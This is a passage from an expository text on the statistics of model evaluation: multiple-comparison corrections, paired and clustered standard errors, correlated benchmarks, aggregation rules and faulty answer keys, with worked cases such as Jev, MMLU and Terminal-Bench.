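A claim about the average needs only one test, which uses all 47 results together. The sign test also uses all 47, but it ignores the size of the gaps. If A won its 31 datasets by half a point each and lost the other 16 by three points each, B would have the higher average by 0.7 points. The tally is also an imprecise measure of how often A wins on datasets like these. The 95% confidence interval, which contains the values that the data don't rule out at the 5% level, runs from about 51% to 79%.

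The claim that A is better than B on at least one dataset is much weaker. To support it, a test has to reject the hypothesis that A is no better than B on any of the 47. One extremely small p-value can be enough, and so can many fairly small ones. But rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show which dataset A is better on, or whether there is more than one.

Naming the datasets takes 47 separate tests, and each is another chance of a false finding. If the two models are equally good everywhere and the developer tests each row at the 5% level, the expected number of false findings is

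$$47 \times 0.05 = 2.35$$

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{47} \approx 0.91$$

This is the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false finding among all the comparisons. About half of the false findings would favour A, so the developer of a model no better than its rival would have about a 70% chance of at least one "significant" win to report.

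The number of significant rows can still support the weaker claim that the models differ somewhere. Two equally good models would produce six or more significant rows only about 3% of the time, so six would be fair evidence of a real difference. But the developer couldn't safely claim that all six differences are real, because on average two or three of 47 rows turn up significant by luck.

### Three corrections

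The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 47 datasets, a row counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/47, or about 0.0011. The chance of a false finding is then at most 0.0011 in each row, so the chance of at least one in the whole table is at most 5%, even if the rows are related.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee but finds more. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with

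$$\frac{0.05}{m + 1 - k}$$

It stops at the first p-value above its limit and accepts only the findings before that. The limit can rise because each real difference leaves one fewer row where a false finding could occur.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those declared. It looks for the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{m}$$

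and accepts that finding and every one with a smaller p-value. On average, at most 5% of the accepted findings are false, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

Here are the limits for eight invented p-values, each from a test of whether A is better on one dataset:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
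| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, six results are significant. Bonferroni keeps one, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but that result still counts as significant because the fifth-smallest is below its limit.

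### On how many datasets is A better?

Winning on 31 datasets doesn't show whether A is far better on some of them or slightly better on all of them. If A were far better on 16 datasets and exactly as good as B on the other 31, it would win all of the 16 and about half of the rest, for a total of 31 or 32. With 500 items per test, A would also win about 31 if it were better on every dataset by less than one point.

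Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, propose a way to estimate how many of the differences are real. They test whether A is better on at least $u$ of $N$ datasets, starting with $u = 1$ and raising it until the result is no longer significant. The last value that passes is a lower bound on the number of datasets where A is better, and the chance that it is too high is at most 5%.

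To test a given $u$, they set aside the $u-1$ smallest p-values and check whether the remaining ones still contain evidence of a difference. One version of the test uses Bonferroni's idea:

$$p^{u/N} = (N - u + 1)\,p_{(u)}$$

The other uses a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which combines all the remaining p-values:

$$p^{u/N} = P\left(\chi^2_{2(N-u+1)} \ge -2\sum_{i=u}^{N} \ln p_{(i)}\right)$$

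Here $\chi^2$ is a chi-squared variable whose subscript gives its degrees of freedom. Fisher's version usually finds more, because several unimpressive p-values can add up to good evidence, but it requires independent datasets.

With the eight invented p-values, the Bonferroni version shows that A is better on at least three datasets. It can't show four, because the p-value for $u = 4$ is 5 × 0.027 = 0.135, which is too high. Fisher's version shows that A is better on at least five, with a p-value of 0.023, but can't show six. The developer could then say that A is better on at least five of the eight, but could name only the three that Holm's method accepts.

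In one of their real examples, Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analysing sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven kinds of text. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two of the differences were significant on their own. Using Fisher's version, they could conclude that Mate was better on at least five, because four of the other differences had p-values just under 0.10.

They also simulated 100 datasets on which two systems were equally good. In 96.3% of the simulations, counting the significant rows without correction falsely indicated a difference. The error rate was 2.1% with Fisher's version and 0.1% with Bonferroni's. When many of the datasets were related, these rates rose to 23.4% and 4.6%. Which version suits A and B therefore depends on whether the 47 datasets are independent.

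The method can easily go wrong, as another of their examples shows. They report that the word-tagging system MIMICK beats its rival in at least 16 of 23 languages, but in their own table it scored higher in only 13. The p-values seem to reflect a difference in either direction, so languages in which MIMICK clearly lost, such as Tamil and Basque, count as evidence for it. The method requires p-values that are small only when MIMICK is ahead.

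### How small a gap one dataset can detect

All these corrections start from a p-value for each dataset, which depends on the standard error of the gap. The formula given earlier for a single row treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them question by question, which usually gives a smaller standard error:

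$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same questions. It is usually positive because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Suppose that on the dataset where A answered 430 of 500 items correctly and B answered 420, both were right on 395 items, only A on 35, only B on 25, and neither on 45. The 440 items on which they agree don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 60. The standard error falls from 2.3 points to about 1.5, but the two-point gap is still not significant, with a p-value of about 0.25. A would have needed to win those 60 items by 39 to 21 for the gap to be significant.

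The next table shows the differences that 1,000 items can detect when both models score about 80%. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 for the paired tests.

| Test | Smallest observed gap that is significant | True gap that the test detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one dataset | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| Paired, one dataset | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Unpaired, Bonferroni for 47 datasets | 5.9 points | 7.4 points |
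| Paired, Bonferroni for 47 datasets | 4.1 points | 5.2 points |

The last column is larger because luck can also shrink an observed gap. If A's true lead is exactly 2.5 points, half of all paired tests will show less than that and miss it. Miller therefore advises researchers to calculate the "minimum detectable effect" before running a test. It is the true gap that a test would detect with a chosen probability, often 80%:

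$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,SE$$

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. By this formula, detecting a true two-point gap between models scoring near 80% requires about 3,100 items with pairing and 6,300 without it.

Asking each question more than once also helps, because a model's answers vary from run to run. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would lower the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Each further repeat helps less, because repeats can't remove the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the test.

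#### Questions that come in groups

These formulas assume that each question provides separate information, but some datasets have several questions about one passage or the same question in several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

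The added term compares every pair of questions within each group $c$. It is large when a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong.

Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions, it barely changed.

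#### Very small tests

The usual formulas also fail when a test has few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that standard error bars are adequate for thousands of items but not for fewer than a few hundred. ERNIE's original score of 100% on HumanEval is an extreme case, because the formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score. An exact calculation for 164 correct answers out of 164 gives a 95% interval from 97.8% to 100%. (None of this allows for leaked items.)

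### Tests across datasets

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warned against averaging scores across datasets. A point on one dataset may not mean the same as a point on another, and one extreme result can dominate the average. The paired t-test has the same weaknesses, because it checks whether the average gap between two models' scores differs from zero.

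To compare two systems, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test. It sorts the datasets by the size of the gap between the two scores, ignoring which system won, and gives the smallest gap rank 1. It then adds up the ranks of each system's wins. A large win counts for more than a small one, but no single result can dominate the total.

For 47 datasets the ranks add up to 1,128, so two equally good models would get about 564 each. The same 31 wins can give very different results:

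| B's 16 wins are | Sum of B's ranks | p-value | Result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 16 smallest gaps | 136 | under 0.00001 | A |
| spread evenly | 384 | 0.057 | A |
| the 16 largest gaps | 632 | 0.47 | B |

In the middle case, the Wilcoxon test narrowly misses significance while the sign test narrowly reaches it. A developer should choose the test before seeing the scores, because otherwise it can pick whichever test gives the better result. The Wilcoxon test is the better choice when a point on one dataset means roughly as much as a point on another. The sign test doesn't need that assumption, but it ignores useful information about the size of each difference.

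Demšar shows that a comparison becomes less reliable when researchers count only the wins that are significant on their own, as some do to be careful. Suppose A beats B on each of 1,000 independent datasets, but never by a significant margin. Luck could explain any one of these wins, but it can't plausibly explain all of them. A developer who counted only significant wins would still report no evidence that A is better.

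#### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian methods estimate how likely A is to be better, which p-values don't, by combining the results with an assumption about what was plausible beforehand. *Time for a change* (2016) is a tutorial on using them instead of tests like Demšar's.

If we treat every win rate for A from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before seeing any results, then after 31 wins and 16 losses the probability that A wins on more than half of such datasets is 98.5%. This figure comes from the same tally as the p-value of 0.040, though it seems more impressive. A reader who began almost certain that the two models were equal would end up much less convinced that A is better.

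A more useful version treats small gaps as ties. Suppose a difference of less than one point doesn't matter to a buyer, and 20 of A's wins and 10 of B's are that small. The tally becomes 11 clear wins for A, 6 for B and 30 near-ties. If all mixtures of the three outcomes were equally plausible beforehand, there is a better than 99% chance that a near-tie is the most common outcome. A buyer would reasonably conclude that the two models are usually about equally good, even though A's lead is significant under the sign test. The answer depends on the one-point limit, so the developer should set it in advance too.

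### Several models at once

Developers usually compare a new model with several rivals, and each rival adds more tests. If A's developer had also compared A with model C, and would have advertised a lead over either, the Bonferroni limit for each tally would be 0.025, and A's lead over B, with a p-value of 0.040, would no longer be significant. Comparing A with five rivals on each of the 47 datasets would take 235 tests, and almost 12 false findings would be expected if all six models were equally good.

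Demšar's solution starts with the Friedman test, which checks whether the models differ at all. It ranks the models on each dataset, then tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a second test compares the models in pairs to find which ones differ. In one of his examples, with four versions of a program on 14 datasets, the first test found a significant difference among the versions, but the second couldn't identify which pairs differed at the 5% level.

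Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the question-by-question approach to several models. It splits each result into an effect of the model, an effect of the question and leftover noise:

$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m}$$

The average score is $\mu$, the advantage of model $m$ is $\alpha_m$, and $\delta_i$ measures how easy question $i$ is for all the models. With only two models, this is equivalent to Miller's paired test.

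Mandujano Reyes tried the method on six open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three after. One of those three pairs, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, narrowly missed significance under a second reasonable method, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033.

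In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one false finding 19% of the time. The rate would be 26% if the tests were independent, but the pairs share models, so their errors tend to occur together.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to a published table of nine models' MMLU scores, which allows 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Even a test as large as MMLU, with 14,042 questions, may not establish which model ranks first.

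But Chandrahas had only the total scores and so could not run a paired test. If the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, all three gaps would be significant even after the correction. Readers would therefore have learned more about these rankings from published results for each question than from a milder correction.

### A real case: Jev on 37 datasets

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison much like the one between A and B. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, takes a passage and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The researchers wrote one request template for each of 37 datasets, froze it before the test, and sent the same requests to Jev and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B.

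Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, lower on 9 and the same on one. Leaving out the tie, the sign test gives

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1}{2^{36}} \sum_{k=27}^{36} \binom{36}{k} \approx 0.004$$

The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.001 on the published scores, but it ranks gaps in accuracy alongside gaps in correlations and other measures, so the sign test is safer here. Jev beat Gemma on all 37 datasets. If the datasets were independent, one of two equally good models would win all 37 about once in 69 billion comparisons. This is considerably stronger evidence than 31 wins out of 47, and losing one or two of the wins wouldn't undermine it.

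#### What the intervals show

To judge individual datasets, Deußer and colleagues used the bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval for each score. This method repeatedly draws a random sample of the test items, in which an item can appear more than once, and measures how much the score changes. Jev's interval didn't overlap with Qwen's on 11 of the datasets that Jev won, but the intervals overlapped on all nine that Qwen won.

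Checking whether the intervals overlap is stricter than testing the gap directly. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but in an unpaired test the gap is significant once it exceeds 2.77. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, so the overlap in the other 16 wins isn't evidence that the models are equal on those datasets.

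Checking whether intervals overlap doesn't automatically correct for multiple tests, though. If the models' answers were unrelated, each pair of intervals would fail to overlap by chance about 0.6% of the time, and the chance of at least one false finding across 37 datasets would be about 19%. But both models answered the same questions, so their answers are probably correlated. A correlation of about 0.25 is enough to make the overlap check as strict as Bonferroni, so most of the 11 leads would probably remain significant after that correction.

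Readers also need to know what kind of interval a chart shows. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that when AI companies draw error bars at all, they nearly always show one standard error each way. These bars are about half as long as 95% intervals. Two of them can fail to overlap when the p-value is as high as 0.16, so a gap between them doesn't establish significance even in a single test.

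Some of Jev's intervals are probably too narrow because the bootstrap treated every item as independent. SIB-200 has 41,820 items, but they are 204 sentences in 205 languages. Jev led Qwen by only 1.5 points (81.5% to 80.0%), yet their intervals don't overlap. In the extreme case where each sentence gave the same result in every language, the test would be only as precise as one with 204 items. If the two models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would then be about 2.8 points, and the lead could be luck. The effective number of items is somewhere between 204 and 41,820, since accuracy varied enormously by language. Jev's 8.9-point lead on Belebele, which has 900 questions in 122 languages, would be statistically significant even in the extreme case.

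#### Significant leads with other explanations

Jev's 10.1-point lead on MMLU is far too large to be luck, but Deußer and colleagues don't trust it. Jev scored higher on subjects that require a lot of calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), even though it answers in one step and its developer lists arithmetic as a weakness. Both open models did worse on the calculation subjects, as did all three models on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark.

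The researchers then tested for simple kinds of memorisation. Moving the answer options to different letters left Jev's score unchanged, so it hadn't just learned which letter was right. Without the question, its score on the calculation subjects fell to 31.5%, close to guessing, so it hadn't just learned the options either. Jev could still have memorised whole questions with their answers. Deußer and colleagues think exposure to the test is the most plausible explanation, and suggest checking by changing the numbers in the problems.

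Another clear lead depends on the choice of cut-off. In the AGB-DE dataset, the models had to flag legally void clauses from German consumer contracts. Jev led by 20.4 points because Qwen gave no clause a probability above the 50% cut-off. With a cut-off chosen for each model from training data, the lead shrank to 2.5 points.

Without the wins on MMLU and AGB-DE, the tally is 25 to 9, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.009, so the overall claim doesn't depend on those two results. The claim applies only to the conditions of the test, in which Qwen received prompts written for Jev and wasn't allowed to reason before answering.

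### Does correction hide real differences?

Strict corrections miss many real differences, and Demšar calls Bonferroni very conservative. Suppose A is truly two points better than B on all 47 datasets, with 500 items each and scores around 85%. With paired tests and a correlation of 0.5, about 11 of the 47 differences would be significant without correction, but only about one would be after Bonferroni. A reader who took the corrected table as a complete list of the datasets where A is better would miss nearly all of them.

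But the same data would clearly support the overall claim, because A would win about 42 of the 47 datasets and the sign test would give a p-value far below one in a million. This single test needs no correction for the number of datasets. A developer needs the correction only to make claims about individual datasets, and 500 items are too few to detect a two-point gap reliably in any one of them. Leaving out the correction would add false findings without fixing the shortage of items.

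The choice of correction can also depend on how serious a mistake would be. Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing programs, because researchers must decide what share of false findings they can accept. Dror and colleagues see it as a reasonable choice when there are many datasets and a few errors do little harm. Benjamini–Hochberg makes sense for a developer looking for A's weak spots, since a false lead only means some extra testing. Holm's method is the better choice for an advertisement that A is the better model on one named dataset, because a customer may see only that claim.

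A's developer can therefore claim a modest overall lead from the 31 wins, if the datasets are independent and A was compared only with B. The developer can't name any dataset on which A is better without the p-values for the individual datasets.

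## How many separate and sound measurements 47 datasets contain

The p-value of 0.040 for A's 31 wins is correct only if the 47 results are independent. But many benchmark datasets are related, and a model that does well on one will probably do well on others related to it.

Some datasets share test items. MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems, and MultiPL-E takes its programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. In one analysis, Lin and Lin traced such links among 120 benchmarks and found 60 families. At that rate, 47 datasets would come from about 24 families.

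Other datasets share a format or a skill. Newer models' lead on MMLU came mostly from skill with lettered answer options, which would help a model on every dataset that uses them. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where a model that does well on college questions tends to do well on high-school ones. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined a leaderboard that tests whether models can call outside software correctly. Its 20 categories behaved like seven groups, and scores on simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript had a correlation of 0.84.

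### The effective number of datasets

The effective number of datasets is the number of independent datasets that would carry as much information as the related ones. To derive it, let $x_j$ be 1 if A wins on dataset $j$ and −1 if B wins. If the models are equally good, each $x_j$ is zero on average and has a variance of 1. Let $r$ be the average correlation between the results on two datasets. The average of $n$ results then has the variance

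$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n + n(n-1)r}{n^2} = \frac{1 + (n-1)r}{n}$$

The average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent results would have a variance of $1/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless, because it means that two datasets favour the same model 55% of the time instead of 50%. But it reduces 47 datasets to the equivalent of about eight:

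| Average correlation $r$ | Effective number of datasets | p-value for 31 wins to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.60 |

The p-values come from a normal approximation to the sign test. If two models are equally good and the datasets are independent, the number of wins for either model has a standard deviation of 3.4. A correlation of $r$ between results on different datasets multiplies this by $\sqrt{1 + 46r}$, which gives 8.1 when $r$ is 0.1. A's 31 wins would then be unremarkable, because they are 7.5 more than an even split, which is less than one standard deviation.

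Adding more datasets of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$. If the correlation $r$ is 0.1, a thousand datasets would be equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones.

The formula uses only the average correlation, so it also works when most datasets are unrelated. Suppose the 47 consist of nine groups of five related datasets and two datasets unrelated to any others. If the correlation is 0.5 within a group and zero otherwise, the average over all pairs is 0.04. The effective number is then 16, and the p-value for A's lead is 0.23.

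Nobody can work out $r$ from the table for A and B alone, because A may have won 31 datasets either by being better in general or by being good at one thing that many of them share. To tell which, a researcher would need results for many other pairs of models.

### One general factor, and what it leaves out

Researchers have mostly studied the related question of how many hidden quantities account for the differences in models' scores, usually with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

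Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks into one score. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were positive and fairly even, so it looks like general ability. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude.

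Other studies found a stronger first factor. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. In the parts of the table with no gaps, the first factor captured 78% to 90% of the variation, and the first two together captured over 90%. But those parts are small, and the one with the most benchmarks covers only six models on 13 benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers 54 agent benchmarks, the first factor captured 73.7% of the variation when eight models all ran in the same harness. With 16 combinations of model and harness, its share fell to 67.1%, and the second factor captured 10.1% and reflected the choice of harness.

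Sha and Zhao turn such results into a single number. If $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation captured by component $i$, their effective dimensionality is

$$ED = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when one component captures everything and $K$ when $K$ components capture equal shares. For the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, it was 1.7. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96, so the leaderboard counted almost the same result twice.

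#### Why these figures can't simply go into the formula

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. In the formula, $r$ should be the correlation that remains between the results of two models with equal general ability. Much of the 0.73 exists because some models are better than others at nearly everything, so using it as $r$ would wrongly reduce the 47 datasets to 1.4. If A is one of those better models, it should win on many datasets at once, which is what its developer claims.

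The correlation between two tests depends on which models are included, and a wide range of models makes almost any two tests agree. Epoch AI notes that one of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between the mathematics test MATH and the murder mysteries in MuSR across 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188.

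The value of 0.1 is therefore illustrative, not measured. It could be too high for a varied list of datasets, or too low for one where half the tests are coding tasks run in the same harness.

Most of the 47 datasets can still be useful even if there is a strong general factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict the rest of a model's published scores from five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.9 points. Those predictions are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but the error is larger than many of the gaps that developers advertise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that a predicted score can't show where a model fails or whether the test was in its training data.

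### Keeping more benchmarks without counting copies

Using only a few carefully chosen benchmarks reduces redundancy but discards information. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin try to keep all the benchmarks while reducing the influence of near-copies. They tested the method on their table of 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, with 10.3% of the cells filled.

They first fit a curve for each benchmark, so that easy and hard tests can share one scale. A model with ability $\theta$ has an expected score on benchmark $i$ of

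$$f_i(\theta) = \Phi(a_i(\theta - b_i))$$

where $b_i$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_i$ measures how sharply it separates models. They then weight each benchmark by

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance in meaning between the descriptions of benchmarks $i$ and $j$, and $k$ is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards zero as they become less similar. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and five identical ones get a weight of 1/5 each. The weights of all 148 benchmarks add up to about 104.

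#### What the extra benchmarks add

Lin and Lin compared the full collection with a selection of ten well-known benchmarks. They hid whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the same models using what remained, and measured how well that ranking matched the hidden results. For models with at least three scores in the selection, using the full collection raised the rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. For the larger group of models with at least one such score, it rose from 0.765 to 0.802.

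Giving every benchmark equal weight produced almost the same gain, so the gain came from the extra benchmarks rather than the weights. After Lin and Lin removed the 38 benchmarks with conflicting test procedures, however, the gain in the larger group was 0.024 and no longer significant. They found a clear gain on BIG-bench, an older collection, where using the full set of tasks instead of ten raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.25.

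#### When copies enter the table, and when the weights backfire

The weights matter more when a table includes the same benchmark repeatedly. Lin and Lin added four exact copies of a benchmark to the table, ranked the models again, and repeated this for eight benchmarks. Models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights, although one model still moved by 44 places with the new weights. When the copies had reworded descriptions, the average was 0.96.

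The method does worse than equal weighting when few models have scores on the copies. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the four copies, the average shift was 0.76 places with the new weights and 0.68 with equal ones. The new weights give the original and each copy a fifth of the test's weight. The test therefore counts at full weight for a model with scores on all five, but at only a fifth of that for a model with a score on just the original, so it has little effect on that model's result.

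This is a realistic problem. Lin and Lin found that for 66 of the 148 benchmarks, at most a quarter of the models with a score also had one on the benchmark with the most similar description. Their solution is to calculate the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks on which it has a score. This cut the average shift in the quarter-coverage case to 0.15 places.

The original weights would work as intended for A and B, which both have scores on all 47 datasets. But after allowing for general ability, Lin and Lin found almost no correlation (0.01) between how similar two tasks' descriptions were and how closely models' results on them moved together. So although their weights deal well with copies, they are a poor way to estimate $r$.

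### Averages, win counts and mean ranks

Even for a table without copies or gaps, the choice of how to combine the results can decide the winner. Here are invented scores for three models on four datasets:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| Dataset 2 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| Dataset 3 | 40 | 41 | 60 |
| Dataset 4 | 64 | 70 | 69 |
| Average score | 65.3 | 66.5 | **70.5** |
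| First places | **2** | 1 | 1 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.0 | **1.75** | 2.25 |

Each of the three developers could truthfully claim to have the best model, using a different measure. Model C has the best average because of one large win, Model A comes first most often, and Model B has the best mean rank because it never comes last.

With only two models and no ties, counting first places and averaging ranks always give the same ordering, so the choice for the 47 datasets is between counting first places and comparing average scores.

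The overall score also depends on which kind of average is used. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) recalculates one set of GPT-4o results on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark. The score is 22.1% if every task counts equally and 21.5% if every question does. The benchmark's official rule is a harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight, with a small amount added so that one zero doesn't make the whole average zero. That rule gives 7.9%, or 4.3% without the added amount.

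Weights can matter as much as the rule. When Sha and Zhao randomly weighted the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different model came first 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st of 4,576 on MATH.

#### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024) show in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that part of this problem is unavoidable. Like Gordienko and colleagues, they treat a leaderboard as an election. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow then implies that, under any reasonable rule based only on each dataset's ranking, the order of two models can depend on which other models are in the table.

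Their example has nine tasks and three models. The models finish in the order 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, 2, 3, 1 on three, and 3, 1, 2 on the last two. Counting every win over a single rival on a single task, models 1 and 2 tie with ten each. Now add a fourth model that finishes just behind model 2 on every task. Model 2 beats it nine times and model 1 beats it six times, so model 2 now leads by 19 to 16, although the first three models' results haven't changed. (The paper gives model 1 a total of 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

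Zhang and Hardt then measured the diversity and sensitivity of real benchmark collections. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after a change that shouldn't matter. For collections that average scores, they replaced some correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their order. For collections that use win rates, they added weaker models. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 across the collections that average scores and 0.61 across those that use win rates.

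The sensitivity figures describe the worst case, because a program searched for the most disruptive change. It could randomise nearly all the answers on a task, which amounts to dropping the task. Ordinary changes would move the rankings less. But the trade-off affects any attempt to fix the 47 datasets. Near-copies will give a stable ranking because they all repeat one measurement, while varied datasets raise the effective number of measurements but make the result depend more on how the developer weights them.

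### Wrong answer keys and broken tasks

A dataset also has to measure something correctly, and recent audits found many faults in difficult tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths questions. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of hard-to-classify images. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks.

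These rates don't apply to an average dataset. *Hard or Mislabeled?* explains that hard tests attract errors because of how people build them. If a designer keeps only the items that good models fail, the test will collect items with wrong answer keys, because correct answers to those items are marked wrong.

Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, points out that developers build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the wrong answers along with the questions. Two datasets can therefore share the same errors. Land's method flags suspicious items from the pattern of models' answers. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The method can also help detect leaks, because a model that agrees unusually often with wrong answer keys may have seen them.

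#### What faults do to a comparison

If a share $\rho$ of the items is faulty and both models score equally on those items, a true gap of $g$ points shrinks to

$$g' = (1 - \rho)\,g$$

With 31% of the items faulty, a two-point lead shrinks to 1.4 points, and a test would need about twice as many items to detect it. Faults that affect both models equally hide real differences without creating false ones. Faults are more harmful when they affect one model more than the other, as when a tight time limit stops only the slower model.

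Terminal-Bench is a good example because its developers repaired the tasks and tested the same agents again. The release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) describes faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had since changed. Eight didn't allow enough time or computing resources for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One, for example, asked for a database query in one dialect and checked for another. Most agents scored higher after the repairs. The largest gain was 12.1%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code agent program.

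The ranking changed much less than the scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, which corresponds to a typical move of about one and a half places. This supports the ranking view for agents ranked far apart, but neighbouring agents could still have swapped places.

Repairs to other tests had similar effects on scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI reported that FrontierMath scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar.

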